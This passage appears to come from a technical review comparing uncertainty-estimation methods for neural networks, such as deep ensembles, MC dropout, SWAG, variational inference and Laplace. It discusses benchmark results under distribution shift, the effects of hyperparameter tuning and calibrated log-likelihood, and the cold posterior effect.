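| MC dropout | 0.771 | 0.034 | 3.046 | 0.043 | 0.577 | 0.085 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.653 | 0.037 | 2.446 | 0.032 | 0.552 | 0.100 |
| Variational inference | 0.823 | 0.064 | – | – | 7.479 | 0.254 |
| Last-layer dropout | 1.086 | 0.136 | 2.858 | 0.071 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
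| Last-layer variational inference | 1.158 | 0.135 | 3.504 | 0.106 | 0.633 | 0.127 |

Deep ensembles had the best NLL and the best median Brier score on all three datasets, but not always the best ECE. Ovadia and colleagues wrote that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling on the two photograph datasets. On ImageNet, it did so on ECE but not on NLL or the Brier score, where it did worse than even the single network (0.754 against 0.733 for the Brier score).

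The paper's formula divides the Brier score by the number of labels, but its tables must contain the undivided sum, because the single network's median of 0.425 on CIFAR-10 would be impossible if the sum were divided.

Accuracy and uncertainty quality both fell for every method as shift grew. A good score on clean data did not reliably predict a good one on shifted data. At the 25th percentile of the CIFAR-10 corruptions, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensemble (0.022 against 0.031), but at the 75th its ECE was higher (0.180 against 0.110). On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits and the best Brier score on heavily shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that the MNIST ranking does not carry over to other datasets.

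Variational inference was also hard to train. Training it on CIFAR-10 required removing batch normalisation (a standard rescaling step between layers), changing the activation function and treating only one layer in each block as uncertain, so its score is for a somewhat different network. On Criteo, its scores were identical at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of shift, with a Brier score of 0.512. About a quarter of the examples are clicks, so a model that always predicted "no click" with near certainty would score about 0.5, and training seems to have collapsed to something similar.

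Some of the ensemble's lead could come from its size. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single network and in the dropout network. This roughly quadruples the weights, which comes close to the total in five networks, the number that gave most of the ensemble's gain. Neither network became more accurate or better calibrated under medium or heavy shift, so size alone does not explain the lead in this experiment.

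On Criteo, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once random replacement affected more than 60% of the categories.

### How the ranking changes between clean and corrupted images

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, repeated the corrupted CIFAR-10 test with newer methods. They also ensembled approximate posteriors, for example by combining several SWAG runs into a SWAG ensemble. Wilson and Izmailov had proposed this to cover each region of good weights in more detail than an ordinary ensemble does.

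They also used a signed version of ECE. With acc and conf for the accuracy and mean confidence in a bin B, and N for the number of predictions, it is

sECE = Σ (|B| / N) (acc(B) − conf(B))

A negative value means overconfidence. Without the absolute value, overconfident and underconfident bins cancel out, and the sum is the overall accuracy minus the mean confidence. It can therefore be zero for a classifier that is far too confident on half its predictions and equally underconfident on the rest. Seligmann and colleagues also reported the ordinary ECE and found that the two nearly always had the same magnitude, because most models were either overconfident or underconfident almost everywhere.

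| Method | NLL, clean | NLL, level 1 | NLL, level 3 | NLL, level 5 | sECE, clean | sECE, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.296 | 0.518 | 0.863 | 1.494 | −0.045 | −0.217 |
| MC dropout | 0.216 | 0.400 | 0.733 | 1.312 | +0.007 | −0.141 |
| SWAG | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.593 | 0.927 | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.387 | 0.682 | 1.296 | 2.413 | −0.046 | −0.268 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.174 | 0.305 | 0.518 | 0.937 | +0.003 | −0.075 |
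| MC dropout ensemble | 0.186 | 0.335 | 0.594 | 1.063 | +0.031 | −0.069 |
| SWAG ensemble | 0.258 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.841 | +0.099 | +0.082 |
| Bayes by Backprop ensemble | 0.228 | 0.394 | 0.741 | 1.411 | +0.018 | −0.114 |

The SWAG ensemble has the worst NLL of the four ensembles on clean images and the best at the highest corruption level. At that level, SWAG on its own does about as well as a deep ensemble, with a fraction of the training compute.

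Differences in confidence may explain this result. Between clean images and level 5 corruption, the single network's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 68.9%, but its mean confidence fell only from 97.0% to 90.6%. The deep ensemble's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 73.3% and its mean confidence from 94.1% to 80.8%. The SWAG ensemble's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 72.8% and its mean confidence from 84.1% to 64.6%. Its confidence was about ten points below its accuracy on clean images, but this caution became useful once accuracy fell sharply. The deep ensemble would still be the better choice for mild corruption, since it led at levels 1 and 3.

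### A common library

Comparisons across papers are hard partly because each group writes its own version of every method. Nado, Band and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Baselines*, tried to fix this with a shared library of code. It has 83 baselines, made from 19 methods and nine tasks. Each baseline combines a network, a training dataset and a set of metrics, and comes as a self-contained program that other researchers can copy and change. Nado and Tran (2021), in *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, list five of the datasets:

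| Dataset | Predicts | Training examples | Test datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | One of 10 classes | 50,000 | 3 |
| ImageNet | One of 1,000 classes | 1,281,167 | 6 |
| CLINC | Which of 150 requests a user is making | 15,000 | 2 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Probability of the eye disease | 35,126 | 1 |
| Wikipedia toxicity | Probability that a comment is toxic | 159,571 | 3 |

Every task has at least five metrics, covering accuracy, calibration error, prediction time and selective prediction, in which the model may decline to answer. The programs compute these on ordinary test data, and also on shifted data for tasks that include it.

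The paper lists twelve methods for ImageNet and eleven for CIFAR, but only four for diabetic retinopathy, three for CLINC and one for MNIST. Several of the ImageNet methods are meant to provide an ensemble's benefits with fewer computing resources. In BatchEnsemble, for instance, the members share most of their weights and each has a small correction of its own. SNGP uses a single network and replaces its last layer with a Gaussian process.

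The main results figure in Nado and colleagues' paper plots accuracy and ECE for eight methods on ImageNet and three altered or newly collected versions of it. They explain in a footnote that they omitted the legend to discourage readers from using the figure to rank the methods, and they point to leaderboards in the code repository instead. The figure therefore shows that competitive implementations exist, but not which is best. The repository was still receiving updates in April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

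To compare ensembles that need less compute with ensembles of independently trained networks, Vetrov and co-authors (2020) proposed the "deep ensemble equivalent", the number of independently trained networks needed to match a method's test performance. On image classification without distribution shift, they found that many sophisticated ensembling techniques performed only as well as an ensemble of a few such networks.

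### Shifts from real applications

Artificial blur and noise may poorly represent how data change after a model is deployed. Seligmann and colleagues therefore used six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in ways that might occur in real use.

| Task | Predicts | New in the test data | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area, from satellite images | Other countries | ResNet-18 |
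| iWildCam | 182 animal species, from camera traps | Other camera locations | ResNet-50 |
| FMoW | 62 kinds of land use, from satellite images | Other years | DenseNet-121 |
| RxRx1 | 1,139 genetic treatments, from images of cells | Other laboratory batches | ResNet-50 |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Scored on the worst demographic group | DistilBERT |
| Amazon | Stars given in a review | Other reviewers | DistilBERT |

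They tried a seventh dataset, Camelyon17, but excluded it. Most of the apparent drop in performance under shift came from batch normalisation, which rescaled the new images with statistics from the training images. When they computed the statistics from the test batch instead, the performance gap between familiar and new data disappeared.

Only the PovertyMap networks started from random weights. The others had already learned a related task and were fine-tuned (trained further) on the new data. The next table shows the NLL on the shifted test data. Its last row is the logarithm of the number of labels, which is the NLL from giving every label the same probability.

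| Method | iWildCam | FMoW, worst region | RxRx1 | CivilComments, worst group | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.514 | 5.439 | 7.197 | 1.455 | 0.815 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.068 | 3.446 | 5.677 | 1.416 | 0.800 |
| SWAG | 1.317 | 4.913 | 7.549 | 0.872 | 0.840 |
| SWAG ensemble | 1.009 | 3.243 | 5.824 | 0.819 | 0.828 |
| Bayes by Backprop, last layer | 1.543 | 6.674 | 6.837 | 2.192 | 0.898 |
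| Bayes by Backprop ensemble | 1.164 | 4.174 | – | 1.801 | 0.748 |
| Equal probabilities | 5.204 | 4.127 | 7.038 | 0.693 | 1.609 |

Ensembles made a large difference on the three image tasks. The single network was so overconfident on FMoW's worst region and on RxRx1 that its NLL was worse than that of a uniform guess, while the deep ensemble's NLL was much better than a uniform guess's. Replacing the plain members with SWAG models helped slightly on iWildCam and FMoW but made NLL slightly worse on RxRx1. Seligmann and colleagues also describe the gain from ensembling approximate posteriors instead of plain networks as small.

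The error bars on the ensembles are probably too narrow, because any two ensembles share four of their five members. To save compute, the researchers trained only six networks and formed each ensemble by leaving out a different one.

The RxRx1 results also show that a model can have a low ECE and still be very inaccurate. iVON, a variational method that learns the same kind of independent Gaussians as Bayes by Backprop but with a different optimiser, had an ECE of 0.009, against 0.071 for the deep ensemble. But its accuracy was 0.3%, against 12.2% for the ensemble. It had learned almost nothing, and its ECE was low because its confidence was also low.

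The Laplace approximation did badly on two of the image tasks. Its accuracy on RxRx1 was 1.0% with ten samples of the weights and 6.1% with a hundred, while the single network it started from had 8.3%. Seligmann and colleagues suspect a fundamental failure of the approximation. But to treat all the methods alike, they averaged predictions over sampled weights instead of using the linearised version that Daxberger and colleagues recommend. The result is therefore evidence against sampled Laplace, but much weaker evidence about the linearised version.

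### A regression task with the wrong noise level

All the methods had similar accuracy on PovertyMap, within wide error bars. Their log-likelihoods differed greatly, but a setting that they all shared accounts for much of this. Seligmann and colleagues fixed the standard deviation of the noise at 0.1, the value a single network reached when it learned the noise along with its weights. On the shifted images the single network's mean squared error was 0.267, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.52, five times the stated noise. The Gaussian formula then gives an NLL of

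½ log(2π) + log(0.1) + 0.267 / (2 × 0.01) = 11.97

and the reported figure is 11.95. Suppose instead that the network had used a constant error bar of 0.42, which matches its errors on unshifted test images. The same formula gives about 0.81 on the shifted images. That would beat every method in the study, the best of which scored 3.57. (The reported figures are averages over five splits of the data, so this calculation is approximate.) The ranking by log-likelihood mostly shows which methods added the most spread to a noise level that was far too low. The UCI tables had the same problem.

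Regression under real shift has had less attention than classification. The 2021 Shifts benchmark covers weather prediction, machine translation and vehicle motion. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) tests three regression metrics on the Shifts weather data. One divides the RMSE by the square root of the mean predicted variance, so a value near 1 means the error bars are about the right size on average. For the single network on PovertyMap, the ratio would be about 5.

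### Fine-tuned language models

Ensembles lost their lead on the two text tasks, which both use DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model. On CivilComments, the deep ensemble classified 41.9% of comments correctly in its worst group, and a single network 42.0%. On Amazon, reviewers are ranked by how accurately the model predicts their ratings, and the main metric is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Both scored 45.3%.

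Bayes by Backprop, which had done poorly on several image tasks, was much more accurate on the two text datasets. Applied to the last layer only, it reached 53.7% on CivilComments and 52.7% on Amazon. It took about twice as long to train as one network, compared with four or five times as long for the ensembles. The researchers tested two simple explanations. Weaker weight decay improved the single network on CivilComments but did not close the gap, and restricting SWAG and dropout to the last layer on Amazon did not help them catch up.

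On CivilComments, higher accuracy did not bring better probabilities. Worst-group NLL was 2.19 for Bayes by Backprop and 1.46 for the single network, because Bayes by Backprop was confident in its remaining mistakes. SWAG had the best NLL of the non-ensembled methods at 0.87, which is still worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. One exception to the finding that ensembles do not help is on Amazon, where an ensemble of Bayes by Backprop models cut NLL from 0.898 to 0.748, the best result on that task.

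iVON's results were mixed. On Amazon its NLL was 0.794, slightly better than a single network's, but in the worst group on CivilComments it was 2.20. Training also frequently diverged unless the researchers chose a tight prior.

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that ensembles fail here because all the members start from the same pretrained weights and end up in the same region, which leaves little disagreement to average. This can only be part of the answer, because ensembles worked well with their fine-tuned image networks, which also started from the same weights except in the last layer. Training length does not seem to be the cause, since they made 84,000 updates on CivilComments and 97,000 on iWildCam. They acknowledge that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT, the only language model they tried.

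### Pretrained models in 2026

For networks trained from scratch, deep ensembles are still the strongest baseline. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) write each weight matrix W as a product ABᵀ of two narrow matrices and put independent Gaussians on the entries of A and B. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, this takes 60,000 parameters when A and B are each 15 columns wide, compared with two million for ordinary mean-field inference. The entries of W also become correlated because they share factors. Toure and Stephens report competitive predictions with up to 33 times fewer parameters than a five-member ensemble, and better detection of unfamiliar inputs than mean-field inference. They say deep ensembles can still achieve better likelihood on familiar data.

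Gillis and Trappenberg also call deep ensembles the gold standard in their 2026 survey. They rate methods qualitatively and place some that need only one pass through one network in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

With large pretrained models, the argument is more about compute. Few groups can train such a model several times, so researchers look for methods they can add after training. One option is Bayesian LoRA. LoRA keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small low-rank correction to them, and the Bayesian versions treat this correction as uncertain.

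*Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only its logits. A small added network takes the model's last hidden layer as input and produces a distribution over scaling factors for each input to the model. Each sampled factor rescales the logits, and another function turns the rescaled logits into the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. Dirichlets with parameters (9, 1) and (90, 10) both predict the first class with probability 0.9, but the second represents ten times as much evidence. The final prediction averages over the sampled factors.

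Chun and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and on language models that answer questions. They report better uncertainty estimates than other methods that work on an already trained model, with no loss of accuracy. Their main measure, which differs from NLL, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They consider ensembles, MC dropout and the Laplace approximation too resource-intensive to use in practice on large pretrained models.

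Deep ensembles have kept their lead most consistently where it was first measured, on networks that are practical to train several times. The DistilBERT results are a reason not to assume the same lead for fine-tuned language models.

### One label per input

The ranking of methods can reverse depending on which average a benchmark reports. On CivilComments, SWAG had the best NLL of any non-ensembled method on the worst group but the worst NLL averaged over all groups, at 0.396 against 0.207 for the single network. It was 15 points underconfident on average, which worsens NLL when 88% of the answers are right but improves it in a group where most are wrong. The right average to use depends on which mistakes matter to the people using the classifier.

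A more basic limit is that the labels don't show how confident a classifier should have been. A camera-trap photograph is labeled with one species. If a classifier gives that species a probability of 0.7, the dataset provides no way to check whether 0.7 was the right confidence for that photograph, or whether 0.5 would have been more sensible given the same training data. NLL and the Brier score avoid this problem by scoring each input separately and averaging over many inputs, so they can rank classifiers without a correct level of uncertainty to compare against.

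Seligmann and colleagues had one partial substitute for exact Bayesian predictions, the HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues had drawn for CIFAR-10. They measured how far each method's predicted probabilities were from HMC's using total variation, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree and 1 when they do not overlap. On clean images the SWAG and iVON ensembles came closest, at 0.107, compared with 0.144 for the deep ensemble. Being closer to HMC did not mean a better NLL, where lower is better. The deep ensemble had an NLL of 0.174, compared with 0.258 for the SWAG ensemble, 0.388 for the iVON ensemble and 0.320 for HMC itself. The HMC reference is also open to doubt, since critics have pointed out that the predictions of separate HMC chains agree poorly with each other.

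## Re-runs that change the tuning

A benchmark score depends on both the method and its hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn, such as the length of training, the dropout rate or the width of the prior. People choose them by trying several values and keeping whichever does best on held-out data. Anyone proposing a new method has more reason to tune it carefully than to tune its rivals. Several groups have measured how much tuning matters by re-running known methods on the same data with different settings.

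### A baseline that stopped too early

Mukhoti and colleagues found that researchers were using two versions of the UCI regression protocol. In the original, networks trained for a fixed 40 epochs so that papers could compare running times as well as scores, while in the other, networks trained until they converged. The researchers who introduced four newer methods used the longer version but compared their results, directly or indirectly, with scores from the shorter one.

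One of the four was VMG, a form of variational inference that gives each weight matrix a Gaussian in which rows and columns can be correlated. Its inventors compared it with the published scores for MC dropout. Two later methods were compared only with VMG: HS-BNN, which has a prior that pulls most weights towards zero, and PBP-MV, which combines probabilistic backpropagation with a matrix Gaussian. The fourth was a version of stochastic-gradient HMC, which its inventors compared with scores for PBP and an older variational method.

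Mukhoti and colleagues retrained MC dropout for 4,000 epochs. They then repeated this with a grid search over the dropout rate and the noise level, keeping the pair that did best on a random fifth of the training rows. The table gives the negative log-likelihoods (NLLs), where lower is better.

| Dataset | Dropout, fixed budget | Dropout, 4,000 epochs | Dropout, 4,000 epochs and grid search | VMG | PBP-MV |
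|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.46 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.46 | 2.54 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 2.97 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 3.04 |
| Energy | 1.99 | 1.72 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Kin8nm | −0.95 | −0.97 | −1.14 | −1.10 | −1.28 |
| Naval | −3.80 | −3.91 | −4.45 | −2.46 | −4.85 |
| Power | 2.80 | 2.79 | 2.80 | 2.82 | 2.78 |
| Protein | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.84 | 2.77 |
| Wine | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
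| Yacht | 1.55 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.64 |

(The fixed budget is 40 epochs according to Mukhoti and colleagues, but 400 by Gal and Ghahramani's own account. Both are far short of 4,000.)

On Yacht, VMG had beaten dropout by 0.25, with a score of 1.30 against 1.55. Longer training improved dropout's score to 1.38, and the grid search improved it to 1.25, 0.05 better than VMG. Dropout's RMSE fell from 1.11 to 0.70 with longer training and to 0.67 with the grid search, compared with 0.71 for VMG.

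On Energy, dropout's NLL improved even more, from 1.99 to 1.21, but VMG stayed ahead at 1.06. Both methods now had an RMSE of 0.54, so VMG's remaining lead comes from its error bars, not its mean predictions. Neither method's error bars are good, since at that RMSE the best constant error bar would give an NLL of about 0.80.

VMG was ahead of dropout on five of the nine datasets before the re-run and on two after it. PBP-MV was ahead on the same five both times, so its advantage over dropout does not depend on the short training. Dropout's score hardly changed on Power, Protein and Wine.

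Mukhoti and colleagues concluded that state-of-the-art claims for several methods were wrong. They also wrote that dropout outperformed VMG, HS-BNN and stochastic-gradient HMC and came a close second to PBP-MV. But in their own figures, HS-BNN has the best NLL on Naval (−5.52), and one version of stochastic-gradient HMC scored 1.10 on Yacht, well ahead of tuned dropout.

The three researchers who re-tuned dropout copied its rivals' scores from the original papers. Dropout therefore got a new search while its competitors kept their original tuning, which reversed the old imbalance. One of the three, Yarin Gal, was also a co-inventor of MC dropout. The published negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) for deep ensembles beat dropout's original ones on Boston and Energy, but tuned dropout is slightly ahead on Boston (2.40 against 2.41) and clearly ahead on Energy (1.21 against 1.38). Those ensembles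 had trained for 40 epochs, so these results are not evidence that dropout is better.

### Some methods need the search more than others

Ober and Rasmussen varied the tuning of every version of their neural linear model, which does exact Bayesian regression on the features of a trained network. For most versions they used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, uses it to choose the most promising setting to try next, and repeats. Each search ran for 50 rounds, starting from 10 random settings, to maximise log-likelihood on a validation set a fifth the size of the training set.

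They then ran the same models with values a practitioner might pick by intuition, such as a learning rate of 0.001 and a prior variance of one. They ran mean-field variational inference and MC dropout only with default settings. The next table compares the NLLs of networks with two hidden layers.

| Method | Boston, tuned | Boston, default | Wine, tuned | Wine, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 2.85 | 17.22 | 0.97 | 2.36 |
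| Neural linear, regularised | 2.80 | 227.87 | 0.98 | 194.96 |
| Neural linear, Bayesian noise | 2.58 | 7.76 | 0.98 | 12.49 |
| Mean-field inference | – | 2.82 | – | 0.98 |
| MC dropout | – | 2.70 | – | 1.16 |

The regularised model's RMSE on Wine rose from 0.63 to 0.92, while its NLL rose from 0.98 to 195 because the error bars had shrunk almost to nothing. If all the error bars had the same width, an NLL of 195 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.05, a twentieth of the typical error. Ober and Rasmussen attribute this to the neural linear model's tendency to overfit unless its weights are carefully regularised. They say methods that model uncertainty in every weight are less sensitive to regularisation.

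Tuning significantly improved the log-likelihood of all ten versions tested across the UCI datasets. It also changed the order of the methods. With default settings, mean-field inference beats every neural linear model on Boston and Wine. After tuning, the neural linear model with Bayesian noise beats default mean-field inference on Boston and matches it on Wine. Someone who has the compute for 50 training runs could reasonably choose a different method from someone who has the compute for one, so both rankings are useful as long as each is labeled as default or tuned.

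The search can also aim at the wrong target. On the Naval gap splits, the regularised two-layer model had an NLL of 366 with default settings, far better than the tuned version's 12,295. The validation rows came from the training data, so they had no rows from the gap, and the search had no way to favour settings that widen the error bars there. (Both standard errors are huge, so the size of the difference means little.)

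### Correcting the confidence before comparing

The softmax temperature, the divisor used in temperature scaling, is one of the settings that matter most for classifiers. It takes very little compute to tune, but most papers leave it at 1. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that comparing log-likelihoods at that default can produce an arbitrary ranking, because methods end training with different amounts of overconfidence.

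The overconfident classifier in the earlier worked example had an NLL of 0.93, against 0.50 for a classifier with the same accuracy and more modest confidence. Dividing its logits by 3.3 lowers every confidence of 0.99 to 0.80 and eliminates the gap. The third classifier in that example still has the lowest NLL, because its confidence showed which cases were doubtful, and rescaling the other two by one number cannot add that information.

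Ashukha and colleagues therefore score methods by the calibrated log-likelihood, the log-likelihood at the best softmax temperature. Finding that temperature requires held-out data, and holding out training data would make the models incomparable with those trained on the full set. They instead split the test set randomly in half, fit the temperature on one half and score the other, then swap. They average the results over five random splits.

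On CIFAR-10, scaling removed most of the apparent advantage of several Bayesian methods. A single ordinary network was then about as good as dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation on three of the four network designs. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles moved up to first place on two designs.

Fitting the temperature can also show that a method is better than it looked. Test-time augmentation averages a network's predictions over several randomly cropped or flipped copies of a test image. Adding it to a deep ensemble on ImageNet made the ordinary log-likelihood worse, but with the temperature fitted, it improved a 50-network ensemble's calibrated negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 0.788 to 0.739. The error rate fell from 20.6% to 19.4%. Test-time augmentation also makes a single network a strong baseline. One ResNet-50 averaged over 50 random crops had a calibrated NLL of 0.805,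 the same as ten separately trained networks given one crop each.

Calibrated log-likelihood correlated with accuracy at above 0.95 in these experiments, compared with above 0.86 before calibration, so a ranking by calibrated log-likelihood is close to a ranking by accuracy. It applies only to test data that resemble the training data. Ovadia and colleagues had found that a temperature fitted on clean images helps less once the images are badly corrupted.

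Ashukha and colleagues also object to a popular alternative, measuring how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Models make different mistakes, so each is scored on a different separation task. A model that makes many obvious errors can score higher than one that makes only subtle errors. The objection does not apply to detecting unfamiliar inputs, where every model has to separate the same two groups.

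### How many networks a method is worth

With the scores calibrated, Ashukha and colleagues could compute the deep ensemble equivalent described earlier. Suppose a method has a calibrated NLL of 0.150, an ensemble of four networks has 0.152, and an ensemble of five has 0.149. The method's deep ensemble equivalent is then about 4.7 networks.

The measurements used 128 trained copies of each of four network designs on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or 1,024 networks in all, and 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The next table gives the equivalents when each method averages 100 predictions on CIFAR, or 50 on ImageNet.

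| Method | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 33.8 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 10.5 | 18.8 | – |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 5.8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 6.0 | – |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Laplace | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| MC dropout | 1.1 | 1.5 | – |
| Single network | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first three methods collect their members during one training run. A snapshot ensemble raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles and saves the network at the end of each cycle. Cyclical SGLD also adds noise so the saved networks approximate posterior samples, and saves three per cycle. Fast geometric ensembling uses short cycles that begin from a trained network.

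On VGG-16, MC dropout with a hundred passes performed as well as an ensemble of 1.1 networks, no better than a single network without dropout. Ashukha and colleagues suggest that methods confined to one region of good weights cannot compete with methods that reach several, which agrees with Wilson and Izmailov's argument for ensembles.

How far these methods trail deep ensembles depends on which compute budget is fixed. The table compares methods at the same number of predictions, where deep ensembles nearly always win. On CIFAR, snapshot ensembles, cyclical SGLD and fast geometric ensembling matched the quality of deep ensembles with two to five times fewer training epochs. However, they need many more stored networks, and making a prediction could take up to 25 times as much computation. That matters more for a system that trains once and then serves millions of users than for a research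 group that trains often and predicts little.

The scale also depends on how well the deep ensembles that define it are trained. In one case, a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots performed as well as 100 separately trained networks. Ashukha and colleagues take this as a sign that the members of their deep ensemble were not trained for long enough, even though the researchers had already lengthened the standard training schedule because it underfitted.

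They mostly reused the settings from each method's original paper because they could not search again for every method and ensemble size. But cyclical SGLD improved greatly when they cut the noisy part of each cycle from ten epochs to three on CIFAR-10. The best noise scale for the Laplace approximation ranged from 0.004 to 6.8 depending on the network, the data and whether they used test-time augmentation. They could not reproduce the published results of cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC, a related sampler, with any momentum value they tried.

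### Cold posteriors

The settings so far belong to training or to the final probabilities. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, drew attention to one that changes the Bayesian calculation itself. They raised the posterior to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

T is the posterior temperature, which is separate from the softmax temperature above. At T = 1 the distribution over weights is the ordinary posterior. Below 1 it is sharper, and Wenzel and colleagues call it a cold posterior. At T = 0 only the best-fitting weights remain. Setting T to 1/10 is the same as counting every training example ten times and sharpening the prior to match, so CIFAR-10's 50,000 images count as 500,000.

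If the prior and likelihood are right, the ordinary posterior, at temperature T = 1, should predict best. On a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy and NLL were much better below T = 1/10, and that even T = 0.0001 beat T = 1. For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. In both cases the ordinary posterior did worse than a single network trained with SGD, although it averaged many networks (27 on CIFAR-10) and took far more computation.

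Cold posteriors improve accuracy, so they do more than correct overconfidence. Dividing a classifier's logits by a positive number can correct overconfidence, but it never changes the top choice and so cannot improve accuracy.

In the film review experiment, the single network trained with SGD overfitted, so Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test score from any epoch. This favours SGD, because nobody could know the best epoch in advance. It makes SGD's advantage over the ordinary posterior less certain on that task, but does not affect the comparison between temperatures.

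Earlier work had also changed the temperature without drawing attention to it. Wenzel and colleagues list four papers that sampled from deep networks with stochastic-gradient MCMC at temperatures of 1/5 or lower, and in at least two of them the cooling was accidental. Users of variational inference do something similar when they shrink the KL term in the objective, which weakens the influence of the prior. Published weights for that term included 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10, and Ashukha and colleagues used between 0.00001 and 0.001. Such small weights leave a variational network close to an ordinary one, which may partly explain why variational inference matched an ensemble of so few networks in their table. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1.

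A score for a "Bayesian neural network" from that period may thus come from a posterior that researchers sharpened until it predicted well. This is legitimate in practice, but it adds a hyperparameter, and a comparison is unequal if only one of the methods had its temperature tuned.

### Explanations for the effect

If the correct posterior predicts badly, something in the calculation must be wrong. Wenzel and colleagues tested the sampling, the prior and the likelihood as possible causes.

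They found little wrong with the sampling. Their sampler passed checks that it was simulating the right process. On small networks with artificial data, it agreed with HMC, and both did best at T = 1, as theory predicts when the data come from the prior. Changing the batch size from 32 to 256 left the best temperature below 1, and an analysis of larger ensembles indicated that having too few samples could not explain the effect.

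The prior looked more suspicious. Random ResNet-20s drawn from the standard Gaussian prior typically assigned nearly every image to the same few classes, an implausible assumption before seeing any data. Changing the prior's width did not remove the effect, which grew stronger with larger networks. Tests of the likelihood, which removed techniques such as data augmentation that do not fit the formula, were slightly inconclusive, but the effect remained.

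Later work has disagreed about the cause of the cold posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues, using HMC, found that cold posteriors were unnecessary and attributed the effect largely to data augmentation. Augmentation shows the network many altered versions of each picture, but the formula counts the picture only once, so there is some reason to count it more often. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that other researchers then found that the effect persisted when they treated augmentation in a properly Bayesian way.

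Other explanations concern the labels, which are less noisy than the model assumes because the people who assemble image datasets filter and clean them. Suppose three annotators had to agree before a picture entered the dataset. If each picks the right label with probability p, all three do so with probability p³, but the standard likelihood uses p. Replacing p with p³ cubes the likelihood, which is a form of cooling.

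A third possibility is that the approximation causes the trouble. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Odgers and others that mean-field variational inference can overstate the uncertainty of predictions while understating the uncertainty of the weights. For example, suppose the prediction is the sum of two weights, each with variance 1 and a correlation of −0.9. The true variance of the sum is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. The best independent Gaussians have variances of only 0.19 each, but they omit the negative correlation that makes the errors cancel. The variance of the sum is therefore 0.38, and cooling reduces it.

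Cheng and colleagues tested how much the effect depends on the approximation. They ran seven methods on three image datasets without data augmentation, using four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. Results varied greatly by method and little by prior family. The two mean-field methods, Bayes by Backprop and iVON, clearly benefited from cooling but were still the weakest at their best temperatures. The linearised Laplace approximation gave mixed results. Ensembles whose members repel each other during training changed little with temperature when the repulsion acted on the weights, and somewhat more when it acted on the predictions. These ensembles often matched or beat the SGD baseline.

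This supports the idea that much of the effect in everyday use comes from crude approximations. Such approximations cannot explain Wenzel and colleagues' original result, which came from a sampler that passed their accuracy checks. Cheng and colleagues kept the scale of each prior fixed, so they tested the prior's shape more thoroughly than its scale.

### Choices that decide a comparison

The most obvious source of unfairness is the size of the search, which is rarely equal across methods even within one study. Cheng and colleagues searched a small grid for every combination of method, dataset, prior and temperature. The grid had 18 configurations for Bayes by Backprop, 12 for iVON and 8 for the Laplace approximation. They acknowledge that the resulting scores may not be the best each method could reach. An equal number of trials would not be perfectly fair either, because a method with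 five sensitive hyperparameters needs more trials than a method with one.

Nado and colleagues describe the tuning in their library, Uncertainty Baselines, more explicitly than most projects do, but mainly for the diabetic retinopathy task. They ran two rounds of 50 trials for that task. The first covered a wide range of learning rates, momentum, dropout rates, variational settings and weight penalties, and the second covered a narrower range they picked by hand around the better results. They also published the tuning results so that others could retune their own methods. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, toxic comments and the CLINC requests, they refer readers to each method's own paper. A table built from those baselines can therefore combine searches of different sizes by people with different interests.

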